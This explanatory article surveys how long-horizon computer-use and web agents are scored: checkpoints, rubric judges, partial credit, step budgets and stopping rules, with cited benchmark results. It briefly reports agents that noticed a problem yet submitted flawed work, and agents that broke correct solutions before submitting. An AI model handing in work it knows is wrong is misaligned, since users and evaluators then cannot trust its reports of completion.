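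Some short tasks are hard partly because they include a step that is trivial for a person but nearly impossible for an agent. In a hotel booking task, the agent has to close an advertisement that drifts across the screen. It takes a screenshot, locates the close button and clicks there, but by then the button has moved. A person may finish the booking in a few minutes, but an agent that can't close the advertisement fails the task even if it gets every other step right.

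The assumption that agents don't repair their mistakes is fairly realistic. The XLANG team classified agents' activity throughout their runs and found that recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of the effort. For Claude Opus 4.7, recovery accounted for under 2% and repair for about 3%. These agents left most tasks unfinished, so the small share probably doesn't mean that they made few mistakes. The team describes runs in which an agent noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway. In the expense task, an agent read the rules and checked the bank charges, but the claim could still contain wrong fields or lack supporting documents.

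Scores have risen quickly since the paper appeared in June 2026, but the published figures are hard to compare. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which Steel.dev identifies as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. For Claude Fable 5.1, Steel.dev lists a partial score of 77.9% and full completion of 41.7%, from a run in which Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard has two entries for Claude Opus 5 with the same settings, at 44.3% and 31.4%, with no explanation for the difference.

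Even the lower figure is well above the 20.6% of Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 5 shows no such lead on short tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports a score of 83.4% for Opus 5 on the original OSWorld, almost the same as the 83.5% for Opus 4.8, though the two scores may come from slightly different versions of the benchmark. A developer who had looked only at short tasks would probably have concluded that the newer model was no better, even though it could complete at least 50% more long tasks.

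## How checkpoints are defined and scored

Most runs on long tasks fail, so the task success rate gives little information about how far an agent got. Checkpoints can measure that progress, but the score depends on what the testers chose to check. A badly chosen checkpoint can lower the score of an agent that did everything the user asked.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A good checkpoint lies on every valid route to the goal, leaves a trace that a program or an LLM judge can detect, and shows that the agent has made real progress. The first condition is the hardest to meet. In the laptop order, the first checkpoint was "search made", but if the shop also has a "Laptops" menu, an agent could find and order the right model without searching. It would score 75% for a perfect order, or zero if the tester accepts only runs that pass all four checkpoints. "Item opened" has the same problem if the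 results page has "Add to Cart" buttons, as does "laptop in cart" if a "Buy now" button leads straight to the checkout.

*OSWorld 2.0* checks its checkpoints for two opposite mistakes. Some checkpoints give credit for work the user didn't ask for. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent could earn credit for a driving route. Other checkpoints reject a correct result, perhaps because of a harmless difference in formatting. To find these mistakes, two people complete each task and several agents attempt it, which can reveal solutions the task's author hadn't thought of.

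The team also scores only the final state, against all the checkpoints at once, so the agent may work in any order. However, the final state doesn't show when a run went wrong.

### Key nodes on live websites

Pan and colleagues define key nodes as steps that every route to the goal must include. One of their tasks is to find top-rated upcoming adventure movies on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The agent can start from the home page or arrive from a search engine, and it can filter and sort the list in either order. All these routes share three key nodes: opening the page of upcoming movies, filtering by genre and sorting by popularity.

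Even this example may penalize a valid route, because an agent could filter the list, compare the ratings itself and give the user a good answer without ever sorting. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may overlook valid routes, in which case key-node scoring marks correct behaviour as a failure.

A program detects a key node by comparing one of three things with a reference: the page's address (URL), the path of the element the agent used (its position in the page's code), or the element's value, such as the text in a search box. There are three ways to make this comparison.

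| Type of match | What passes | URL | Element path | Element value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Something identical to the reference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Include | Something that contains the reference | Yes | No | Yes |
| Semantic | Something a language model considers equivalent | Yes | No | Yes |

For a task to find limousine parking with free wi-fi on Yelp, the program checks that the page's URL contains "WiFi.free". For a task to buy all the extra content for a game on Steam, it checks the exact path of the button the agent clicked. For a task involving a Uniqlo store in Washington, a language model decides whether the agent's search text refers to Washington, D.C.

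The annotators used the URL wherever it reflected the step, as Li and Waldo did in their practice shop. A redesign can change a button's path by moving it, but the page's URL often stays the same.

Pan and colleagues began with 780 Mind2Web tasks. They removed 96 that no longer worked on the live sites and another 142 that were ambiguous or had no clear key nodes. The remaining 542 tasks have 2,439 key nodes, an average of 4.5 each. The second cut removed about one in five of the tasks that still worked, so the benchmark probably over-represents tasks with clear intermediate states.

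The live sites kept changing. Within three months, 7 of the 542 tasks had expired and the recorded route had changed for 11 others. At that pace, about 13% of the tasks would need attention each year. A program replays the recorded routes and reports any step that no longer works, and a person makes the repairs. Repairing a task took about half as much human effort as annotating it originally.

### Completion, success and steps per node

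Pan and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent reaches all its key nodes. Reaching the last node was sufficient evidence of success in only 46 of the 104 test tasks. In the movie task, for example, an agent that never filters the list can still reach the final node by sorting it, but the wrong movies will be on the screen.

Besides the completion rate and the task success rate, they report an efficiency score,

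$$\text{ES} = \frac{L}{P},$$

where $L$ is the number of steps in the run and $P$ is the number of key nodes reached, so lower is better. An agent that completes the laptop order in ten steps and passes four checkpoints scores 2.5. But an agent that makes a search in two steps and then gives up scores 2.0, which looks more efficient. The formula gives no value at all for a run that reaches no key nodes. It is therefore useful only for comparing agents that get about equally far.

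GPT-4 did best of the models tested in 2024, with a completion rate of 48.8%, a success rate of 23.1% and 2.47 steps per key node. The annotators' routes averaged about 1.9 steps per key node across the whole dataset.

Pan and colleagues don't compare the first two figures with what independent passes would produce, but a rough calculation is possible. If GPT-4 had a 48.8% chance of passing each key node, whatever happened at the others, its chance of passing all the nodes in an average task would be

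$$0.488^{4.5} \approx 0.04.$$

GPT-4's actual success rate was almost six times this 4%. That suggests its passes were clustered, so that it completed all of some tasks and little of others. The comparison is crude because 4.5 is the average number of key nodes across the whole dataset, and tasks with only a few key nodes are much easier to complete by chance. If half the tasks had two nodes and half had seven, independent passes would give 12% success. A more extreme split, with one node in half the tasks and eight in the other half, would give about 25%, which is enough to explain the result without clustering.

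If every task counts equally, successful runs account for 23.1 points of the 48.8% completion rate, and failed runs reached only about a third of their key nodes on average. The 48.8% therefore doesn't mean that a typical run got halfway.

### Rubrics in Odysseys

URLs and buttons are poor evidence that an agent has met some goals, such as writing a useful summary of several pages. Two benchmarks from 2026 instead use rubrics, lists of written requirements that an LLM judge checks one by one.

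To build *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) started with the browsing histories of 248 volunteers, who described what they had been trying to do. GPT-5.4 combined related goals into longer tasks or expanded single goals into harder ones, and people reviewed the results. The researchers also wrote 30 tasks. The final benchmark has 200 tasks on the live web, with instructions averaging 272 words. In one of the easier tasks, a user setting up a kitchen wants a recipe for Brussels sprouts with Parmesan and balsamic vinegar, a Dutch oven in a particular size and colour, and a video about dishwasher installation, each left open in its own tab.

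The tasks have 1,225 rubric items, or 6.1 each on average. Each item has a requirement and a description of how to verify it. In each call, the judge, a small Gemini model, receives one item along with the task, the agent's actions and every screenshot, and returns success or failure. To pass an item about a filter, the agent must apply the filter and the screenshots must show its effect. If a website blocks the agent, the item fails.

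Items can require very different amounts of work. For the Dutch oven, the agent only has to open a product page that shows whether the size is available. In another task, one item requires an itinerary with an official game at each of 30 baseball stadiums, so an agent that finds 29 gets no credit for that item.

Jang and colleagues had people check 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. The rubric judge agreed with them 92.6% of the time on whether a run had passed every item. WebJudge, which gives one verdict on the whole run, agreed with them 75.2% of the time. The comparison probably favours the rubric judge, because the people marked the same rubric items that it did, while WebJudge had to infer what the task required. All the runs came from one agent, so the check doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on other agents.

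The two judges differ in more than strictness. Moving from the rubric judge to WebJudge lowers Opus 4.6 from 44.5% to 37.0% and GPT-5.4 from 33.5% to 21.5%, but raises the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B from 13.5% to 18.0%. It also moves Claude Sonnet 4.6 from behind GPT-5.4 to ahead of it.

### Weighted items in MyPCBench

*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of judge for 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer. The computer belongs to Michael Scott, a character from the television comedy *The Office*, and is already logged in to his accounts on 17 imitation web apps, including a bank, an airline and an email service. One task is to check that Pam is among his contacts, then send her $100 with a memo.

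There are 1,191 items, and most tasks give some of them more weight than others. If $s_{i,r}$ is 1 when the agent passes item $r$ of task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_{i,r}$ within each task add up to 1, the task's score is

$$s_i = \sum_r w_{i,r}\,s_{i,r}.$$

The rubric score is the average of $s_i$ over all tasks, and the perfect rate is the share of tasks with $s_i = 1$. As an invented example, suppose the payment to Pam has a weight of 0.6, and the contact check and the memo have 0.2 each. An agent that omits only the memo scores 0.8 on the task, which goes into the rubric average but adds nothing to the perfect rate.

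The judge's instructions add a rule, absent from Odysseys, that an item fails if the agent completes it and later undoes it. However, Jang, Jang and colleagues rely on the comparison with human graders from Odysseys rather than repeating it.

Both benchmarks report average scores, perfect rates and score per step. The average scores and perfect rates below are from runs capped at 100 model calls.

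| Benchmark | Model | Average score | Every item passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odysseys | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 44.5% |
| Odysseys | GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 33.5% |
| Odysseys | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 31.0% |
| Odysseys | Qwen 3.5 9B | 42.6% | 13.5% |
| MyPCBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 55.4% |
| MyPCBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 39.1% |
| MyPCBench | GPT-5.5 | 54.1% | 29.3% |
| MyPCBench | Qwen 3.5 35B | 42.5% | 7.6% |

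On MyPCBench, Qwen 3.5 35B earns about half of Opus 4.6's average score but completes only about a seventh as many tasks. Jang and colleagues say the perfect rate, the share of tasks fully completed, falls faster than the average score because failures occur together. For example, an agent that stops too early also skips the apps it hasn't opened yet.

The perfect rate falls faster than the average score because a single missed item fails the task. For a given average score, failures that occur together raise the perfect rate, as clustered errors do in long tasks. The benchmark averages 6.5 items per task. If Opus 4.6 had passed 81.8% of items independently, it would have completed about 27% of tasks of that length, but it completed 55.4%.

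Score per step is the average of $s_i/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of steps in the run. Unlike Pan and colleagues' efficiency score, it is better when higher, and a run that achieves nothing counts as zero. On Odysseys, GPT-5.4 narrowly beats Opus 4.6, with 1.15% of a task's score per step against 1.06%. However, a step there is one call to the model, and GPT-5.4 issued about two actions per call while Opus 4.6 issued one, so Opus 4.6 would be well ahead per action. MyPCBench counts individual actions, so its figures aren't comparable with those from Odysseys.

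Scores on both benchmarks have since risen. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write programs to control the browser instead of choosing clicks one at a time. It passed every item in 60.1% of Odysseys tasks, up from 33.5%. Opus 4.6 also does much better on Odysseys when allowed more steps.

Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from July, ranks Claude Opus 4.8 first, with a perfect rate of 62.0% and a rubric score of 88.8% in a run of up to 200 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol has a slightly higher rubric score than Opus 4.6 (85.3% versus 85.1%) but a lower perfect rate (55.4% versus 58.2%). Neither difference is large enough to rank the two models. Opus 4.6's figures on the leaderboard are about three points higher than in the original paper.

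### Two agents, five runs each

Larger differences between the scores can arise even from a handful of runs. Suppose two agents each attempt the laptop order five times, in a shop where every route passes the same four checkpoints in the same order: item opened, laptop in cart, shipping filled in and order placed. (The results are invented.)

| Run | Agent A's last checkpoint | Agent B's last checkpoint |
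|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order placed | Order placed |
| 2 | Order placed | Shipping filled in |
| 3 | None | Shipping filled in |
| 4 | None | Shipping filled in |
| 5 | None | Shipping filled in |

Agent A either completes the order or never finds the laptop. Agent B always reaches the last page but usually doesn't place the order.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | 40% (2 of 5) | 20% (1 of 5) |
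| Checkpoint completion rate | 40% (8 of 20) | 80% (16 of 20) |
| Conditional pass rate, item opened | 40% (2 of 5) | 100% (5 of 5) |
| Conditional pass rate, laptop in cart | 100% (2 of 2) | 100% (5 of 5) |
| Conditional pass rate, shipping filled in | 100% (2 of 2) | 100% (5 of 5) |
| Conditional pass rate, order placed | 100% (2 of 2) | 20% (1 of 5) |

Agent A scores twice as high as Agent B on task success but half as high on checkpoint completion. The conditional pass rates don't establish which agent is better overall, but they show that A needs to improve at finding the product and B at handling the last page.

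The three measures are closely related. If $c_1$ to $c_4$ are the conditional pass rates, then

$$\text{task success} = c_1c_2c_3c_4,$$

$$\text{checkpoint completion} = \frac{c_1 + c_1c_2 + c_1c_2c_3 + c_1c_2c_3c_4}{4}.$$

The first checkpoint affects every term of the completion rate, but the last affects only one. If B's pass rate on the last page rose from 20% to 40%, its task success would double, but its completion rate would rise only from 80% to 85%. A developer who tracked only the completion rate might well miss the improvement.

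Conditional pass rates for later checkpoints often come from very few runs. Agent A's 100% for placing the order comes from two runs, and its 95% Wilson interval (34% to 100%) overlaps with B's (4% to 62%). Conditional pass rates also require the checkpoints to come in a fixed order. In the kitchen task, the agent could look for the video before the recipe, so there is no fixed previous checkpoint and the rate has no clear meaning.

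### The argument over partial credit

Completion rates and rubric scores give partial credit, which is most useful when hardly any run succeeds. On the 109 hardest Odysseys tasks, GPT-5.4 passed every item in four, Sonnet 4.6 in two and Qwen 3.5 9B in five. Those counts are too close to rank the three models. Opus 4.6 passed every item in only 12, but its average score on the hard tasks was 53.2%, against 33.8% for GPT-5.4, so it was clearly getting further. Jang, Koh and colleagues add that partial scores could help train weak agents, which would otherwise receive a reward of zero almost every time. The XLANG team objects that pass-or-fail scoring treats an agent that did nothing the same as one that missed only a final check.

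The case against partial credit is that an agent can earn a lot of it without finishing any tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% to 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% to 18.2%). Opus 4.8 used about six times as much output text as GPT-5.5 and gained only five points of partial score, but it completed 20.6% of tasks, over 50% more than GPT-5.5.

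A change can also raise one measure and lower the other. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues added a second model that judged the agent's progress using guidance based on the human-labelled key nodes. GPT-4's completion rate rose from 46.9% to 52.3%, and they concluded that the guidance improved performance. But its task success rate fell from 16.9% to 12.3%, or from 22 tasks to 16 out of 130. A difference of six tasks is too small to show that the guidance did harm, and the second model also decided when to stop, so the guidance was not the only change. But the experiment provides no evidence that the guidance helped the agent finish tasks.

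Partial scores also depend on how finely the testers divide the work. In the example above, a run that stops just before placing the order passes three checkpoints out of four, or 75%. If the testers replaced the shipping checkpoint with one for each of its four fields, the same run would pass six out of seven, or 86%. Weighting the checkpoints can correct for this, but the score then reflects the view of whoever chose the weights about which parts matter most.

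The value of an unfinished task depends on the task. One Odysseys user asks for a spreadsheet of exactly ten knee surgeons in New York, with each surgeon's profile page left open. A list of eight would save that user most of the work, so a score of zero would be too harsh. But if an agent leaves a laptop in the cart, the result is almost useless to someone who wanted it delivered, even if the agent passed three of the four checkpoints. Full completion is therefore the better main score for purchases, payments and bookings. The XLANG team uses it as the primary measure for all its tasks.

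The choice of measure still affects rankings at the top. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard in December 2026, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 (73.1% versus 69.6%), but it completed fewer tasks (33.3% versus 39.3%). Opus 5 at maximum effort leads on both measures.

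## How step budgets, time limits and stopping rules change the score

On Odysseys, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. Task success rates are always measured within some limit, and benchmarks differ in what they limit and in who decides that a run is over.

### Time, steps and tokens

A tester can limit a run's clock time, number of steps, or spending on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that providers charge for.

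A time limit penalizes slow agents. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two agents as they created a restricted user account on a desktop computer. Agent S2 took 50 steps and over 40 minutes. GTA1 took 54 steps and almost twice as long, because at every step it drafts several possible actions and then has a model choose one. Both agents would pass with a limit of 60 steps, but GTA1 would fail with a limit of one hour. Doubling the time limit allows fewer than twice as many steps, because the prompt includes the history of the run and grows with each step. A late step can take three times as long as an early one.

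Measured time also includes delays outside the model, such as a slow site or test machine. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *cua-speedrun* that in the usual desktop set-ups, two to three seconds pass between an action and the next screenshot, mostly because the program pauses for two seconds after every action. When they removed almost all of this delay, GPT-6 Astra's average time per task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds, because screenshots arrived before the screen had changed and the agent had to look again.

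A slow agent can fail even without a time limit. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) describe agents that choose a correct action but fail because the interface changes before the action arrives. In their task with a moving balloon, updating the pending click raised success from 0% to 100%, although the agent responded no faster.

A step budget penalizes agents that take many small actions, and a token limit penalizes long reasoning, so the two limits can favour opposite settings of the same model. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium, the tokens it generated per task rose from 1,598 to 4,125. But its model calls fell from 56.0 to 32.5, its completion time fell from 492 to 268 seconds, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort, it wasted many calls repeating actions that didn't work.

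An agent with a lower step limit can still use more tokens. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compares a plain agent on WebArena with agents that have an added skill or memory module. With up to 20 steps, the plain agent completed 48.6% of tasks and used 106,200 tokens per task. ASI, one of the agents with a module, completed 47.4% with up to 15 steps but used 145,600 tokens per task.

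### Several actions in one step

The laptop order took ten steps because the agent issued one action at a time. An agent that can send several actions at once could type the laptop's name and click the search icon in one step, and later fill in all four shipping fields and submit the form in another. It would need five steps for the same clicks and typing. With a budget of eight steps, the first agent would run out of steps after filling in the form but before submitting it, while the second would finish with three steps left.

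Aggarwal and colleagues therefore count batches and actions separately. Clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter are always three actions, but they can be one batch or three. The table compares two agents on the researchers' 50 tasks from the original OSWorld.

| Average per task | GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Actions | 19.9 | 20.0 |
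| Batches | 7.1 | 16.6 |
| Time | 127 seconds | 127 seconds |
| Tokens generated | 2,060 | 1,564 |
| Model cost | $0.71 | $0.11 |

Gemini and Astra tie on score, number of actions and time, but a budget of ten batches would probably cut off many of Gemini's runs and few of Astra's. A spending limit of 50 cents would probably do the opposite. Batching saves time. When Astra had to send one action per response, its average time rose to 183 seconds, while its score stayed at 91.6%.

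Agents now commonly batch their actions, sending several in one step. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), that agent issues about 40% of its actions in batches averaging 3.1 actions. On Odysseys, GPT-5.4 once sent 24 actions in a single step. It averaged two actions per step, so the 100-step cap allowed it about 200 actions, compared with 100 for Opus 4.6.

### Runs that end at the limit

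When a limit stops a run, the tester knows only that the agent hadn't succeeded yet. It may have been looping or one click from finishing. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents that can end an episode by making a claim. If an agent hasn't made a claim by step 20, the analysis records only that any claim would have come later.

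The same reasoning puts bounds on a success rate. Suppose that out of $n$ runs, $s$ succeed and $c$ fail by reaching the limit. If a larger budget wouldn't change what the agent does in its early steps, then

$$\frac{s}{n} \;\le\; \text{success rate with no limit} \;\le\; \frac{s+c}{n}.$$

The gap between the bounds can be large on WebArena-Pro, a benchmark by Kerboua and colleagues with 300 test tasks and a limit of 50 browser actions. They ran eight models in GenericAgent, a simple program that prompts the model for its reasoning and one action at each step, and report that 878 of 1,683 failed runs (52.2%) reached the limit. Their table of success rates implies about 1,900 failures for these models rather than 1,683, so the share is best read as roughly half.

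They also tested five coding agents, which are programs built to write software, and gave them browser tools. Only 92 of the agents' 633 failed runs (14.5%) reached the limit. The last column of the table shows the published figures with the upper bound applied.

| Agent | Success | Failures that reached the limit | Success if all of those had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 8.0% | 65.3% |
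| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 3.5% | 63.7% |
| OpenCode, Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 20.3% | 68.7% |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 55.7% | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| OpenCode, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 32.1% | 64.7% |
| GenericAgent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3% | 69.2% | 77.0% |

The upper bounds show which results depend on the 50-step limit, but they are not forecasts, since some of these runs would have failed with any budget. More steps could hardly help Claude Code, but they might move Kimi ahead of both leaders. The 25.3% score for Claude Opus 4.7 in GenericAgent gives almost no indication of what the agent could do with more steps.

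The coding agents can look at the page without using up a step, so the budget isn't quite the same for all of these agents. Kerboua and colleagues warn that equal step budgets don't equalize computing resources. Codex and Claude Code tied at 62.3%, but the full set of runs cost $166 with Codex and $386 with Claude Code.

Codex had the best partial completion score (the average share of requirements met per task), at 75.0%. Among the GenericAgent models, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that takes audio and video input directly had the best partial score, 48.5%. It also tied with Gemma 4 31B for the group's best success rate, 30.3%.

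Kerboua and colleagues also give examples of how each model failed, which show that a larger budget would help with only some of the problems. They chose the examples as illustrations, so these don't show how common each problem is.

| Model | What went wrong | Would more steps have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (GenericAgent) | Spent all 50 actions in a support-ticket app and never opened the app where it had to write a summary | Unclear |
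| Gemma 4, both sizes (GenericAgent) | Opened the right sales record, then stopped without giving the answer | No |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (GenericAgent) | Stopped after seven actions with a required song missing | No |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro (OpenCode) | Prepared a sales order that was still marked "Not Saved" at step 50 | Very likely |
| GPT 6.1 Sol (Codex) | Wrote six files on its own machine but didn't get them all into the target folder | Unclear |
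| Claude Opus 5.5 (Claude Code) | Decided that the page it had to publish didn't exist | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (OpenCode) | Counted 11 appearances in a video instead of 9 | No |

### Success plotted against the budget

A tester can raise the budget to find out whether agents that reached the limit were looping or making progress. If they were making progress, the success rate rises and fewer runs reach the limit, but neither figure changes much if they were looping.

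Jang and colleagues measured how the perfect rate on Odysseys changed with the number of steps. In the original runs, which allowed up to 100 steps, the rate stayed near zero for about 15 steps, climbed between steps 20 and 70, and began to level off after 80. But when they gave Opus 4.6 up to 200 steps on all 200 tasks, its perfect rate kept rising, to 59.5% at step 150 and 76.5% at step 200. The share of runs that reached the step limit fell from 39% to 14.5%.

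On the 76 hard tasks for which Qwen-3.5-9B also had runs of up to 200 steps, Opus 4.6's completion rate rose from about 10% at step 100 to 64.5% at step 200, while Qwen completed one task (1.3%) by step 100 and no others after that. Most of Qwen's runs ended without success before the budget ran out. Only 10.5% reached the limit, so even if all of those had eventually succeeded, Qwen would have completed just 11.8% of the tasks.

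*SCOPE* (2025), which presents a method for improving an agent's instructions as it works, gives a clear example of looping. When the original agent was given 50% more steps, its score on GAIA, a set of research questions, rose only from 32.73% to 33.13%, and the number of runs that reached the step limit fell only from 255 to 250. With the improved instructions and the original step budget, the agent scored 56.97% and 139 runs reached the limit.

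Raising the step limit can improve scores up to a point and then have little effect. In *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research tasks, raising the limit from 5 to 10 tool calls improved success and sharply reduced the number of runs that reached the limit. Raising it from 10 to 15 made almost no difference, so the remaining failures probably had other causes.

Agents' rankings may depend on how many steps the tester allows. In *SceneActBench* (2026), where agents work on 3D scenes, the order of the agents changes as the budget grows from 10 to 150 steps. But on WebArena, the plain agent kept its average lead over ASI when both got five more steps. Testing at a single budget is enough to rank two agents only if the same agent leads at every budget.

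A 100-step run on Odysseys took Opus 4.6 about 30 minutes and cost about $2.50. A 200-step run would take at least an hour if late steps are no faster than early ones. Because long runs take time and money, a user may prefer the agent that is ahead at step 50, even if another overtakes it later.

Tighter step limits during training can raise an agent's score. Bai and colleagues trained a web agent with limits of 15, 30 and 45 steps for easy, medium and hard tasks, and then with limits of 10, 20 and 30. The tighter limits raised its best success rate on unfamiliar websites from 38.2% to 42.9%. They suggest that a short limit discourages long, fruitless exploration before the agent succeeds.

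### Who decides that the run is over

One stopping rule has the grader end the run as soon as the goal state appears, as in Li and Waldo's shop, so later mistakes don't count. Another requires the agent to declare that it has finished.

*Are We There Yet?* (2026), which tests agents on desktop commands for blind users, describes an agent that had to add a sheet to an Excel file. It added the sheet but never declared itself finished, and kept adding more. If the grader had stopped the run automatically once the first sheet was added, the run would have counted as perfect. Automatic stopping can also reward luck, because an agent that tries every privacy setting in turn will reach the right one, and the grader will stop it there.

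The best measurements of agents undoing correct work come from programming. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the agent's code after every step and later ran the official tests on each version, without showing the agent the results. If the code first passes at step $F$ and the agent stops at step $S$, the share of the run that comes after the solution is

$$\frac{S-F}{S}.$$

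In the main experiments, the median for successful runs was 35–60%. Agents spent most of those steps checking their work, which is reasonable, since they couldn't see the official tests. But in 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct solution, the agent later broke it and submitted code that failed.

The worst of these cases is large enough to affect a ranking. The model Laguna-XS.2 solved 48.0% of one set of tasks, after ruining 8% of the correct solutions it had reached. A grader that stopped each run at the first correct version would have reported about 52%. The rate for web agents could be lower, because they have no code to keep revising, or higher, because some of their mistakes, such as ordering a second laptop, are harder to undo than a coding error.

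Requiring an agent to declare that it has finished exposes these errors, but it can also fail an agent that completed the task. For Opus 4.6 on Odysseys, Jang and colleagues' figures imply that 10 of the 29 runs that reached the 200-step limit had already passed every item. The judge counted those 10 runs as successes. If the benchmark had required a declaration, the score would have been 71.5% instead of 76.5%.

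A declaration rule also lets an agent stop too early, and the score doesn't distinguish an agent that couldn't finish the task from one that didn't try to. In four of its seven zero-score runs on Odysseys, GPT-5.4 wrote a detailed, correct plan and then ended the run after a few steps. On WebArena-Pro, any message to the user ends the run, so an agent that asks a sensible question fails in the same way as one that gives up.

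Agents often stop too early or keep going too long. In *Are We There Yet?*, stopping too early, continuing without effect and repeating an action together accounted for 19.1% of the attempts that were only partly successful. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) names early stopping and repetitive loops as the two fundamental problems of agents that operate graphical interfaces, and adds a separate check for each. *CANDID* (2026) prompts the model for several alternative next actions whenever it is about to stop, and lets it stop only if every alternative is also to stop. This should prevent many early stops, but a single stray suggestion also keeps an agent going after it has finished the task.

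*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) sets no limit on actions. A run ends when the agent has solved everything, when it declares that it's finished, or after 3,600 seconds. If a model specialized in graphical interfaces wrongly declares success, the program prompts it to continue, and only a second declaration ends the run. The other models don't get this second chance, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the specialized models' scores.

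### What a report has to state

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) is a good model for reporting how runs end. It records exactly one reason for each run, such as the agent submitting its work, a loop detector stopping it, the time limit expiring, or the model's output being too long to contain an action. All of these runs count toward the score and are judged on their final state. If a server fails, the testers repeat the run once and keep both records.

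For two scores to be comparable, the reports also need to agree on, or at least state:

- the limits on time, steps and tokens, including any that no run reached
- whether a step is one action or one model call, and whether looking at the page counts
- whether the agent knew its budget
- who could end a run, and whether a wrong declaration ended it
- how the grader treated runs that reached a limit with the work already done
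- how many runs ended for each reason
- which runs the testers repeated, and why.

If time matters, the report should specify what was timed. Aggarwal and colleagues time the agent from when it receives the instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit, excluding computer setup and grading.

A report can describe most of its budgets, time limits and stopping rules in two sentences. In an invented example, the first sentence states that an agent completed 31 of 50 tasks with at most 50 model calls per task, any number of actions per call, and no limit on time or tokens. The second states that the agent had to declare that it had finished, and that 4 of the 19 failures reached the call limit. A reader could then work out that a larger call budget would have raised the score from 62% to at most 70%.

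## Finding the point where a run is lost

A report that states how every run ended doesn't show where the failed runs went wrong. Suppose a user wants the M3 laptop by Friday. Two sellers offer it, and the agent chooses the one that takes two weeks to deliver. It puts the laptop in the cart, opens the checkout, finds that the laptop can't arrive by Friday and gives up. The agent lost the run when it chose the seller, but the last checkpoint it passed was "laptop in cart". That suggests a problem with the shipping form, though making the agent better at forms would not have helped.

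### Only some runs reach the late checkpoints

Conditional pass rates can also point to the wrong place, because the runs that reach a late checkpoint aren't a fair sample of all runs. Imagine that an agent makes 250 attempts to order a laptop, half of them in simple shops and half in cluttered ones. It passes each checkpoint 80% of the time in simple shops and 20% of the time in cluttered ones. (These numbers are invented.)

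| Checkpoint | Runs left, simple shops | Runs left, cluttered shops | Runs left, total | Conditional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 125 | 125 | 250 | |
| Item opened | 100 | 25 | 125 | 50% |
| Laptop in cart | 80 | 5 | 85 | 68% |
| Order placed | 64 | 1 | 65 | 76% |

Within each kind of shop, the three checkpoints are equally hard. Yet the pass rate among runs that reach a checkpoint rises from 50% at the first checkpoint to 76% at the last, because most runs in cluttered shops fail early. Of the 85 runs that reach the cart, 80 are in simple shops.

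If a repair let every run get past opening the item, task success would rise from 26% to only 34%. Most of the rescued runs are in cluttered shops, and they would fail at the cart or the checkout instead. A developer using the last column could overestimate the gain, because multiplying the table's other two rates (68% × 76%) gives a task success of 52%.

The same selection distorts comparisons between agents. A stronger agent reaches the late checkpoints on harder tasks, so it may look worse there than a weak agent that reaches them only on easy ones.

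Golden logs and key nodes share this weakness, since they also record how far each run got along an expected route. Researchers have tried to pinpoint the cause by giving the agent part of the solution, by recording the site's state throughout the run, and by deliberately changing the site.

### Giving the agent a human plan

If an agent fails despite having a good plan, the problem is probably in how it carried the plan out. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) applied this idea to the 104 live test tasks from WebCanvas. They had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, turn each task's key nodes into a list of subgoals in plain English, averaging three per task, and then corrected the lists by hand. For the task of finding deals at the Great Escape, a Six Flags amusement park, the corrected plan is to open the park's page and then its ticket store.

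The agent works on one subgoal at a time. The subgoal checker, an LLM judge, receives the subgoal, the current page and the action history, and decides whether the subgoal's intended effect has occurred. If so, the agent moves on to the next subgoal; otherwise it keeps trying, up to a limit.

With human plans, GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in 38.5% of tasks, and a separate check of the final result put its completion rate at 36.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is low-level execution, meaning turning subgoals into actions on the page.

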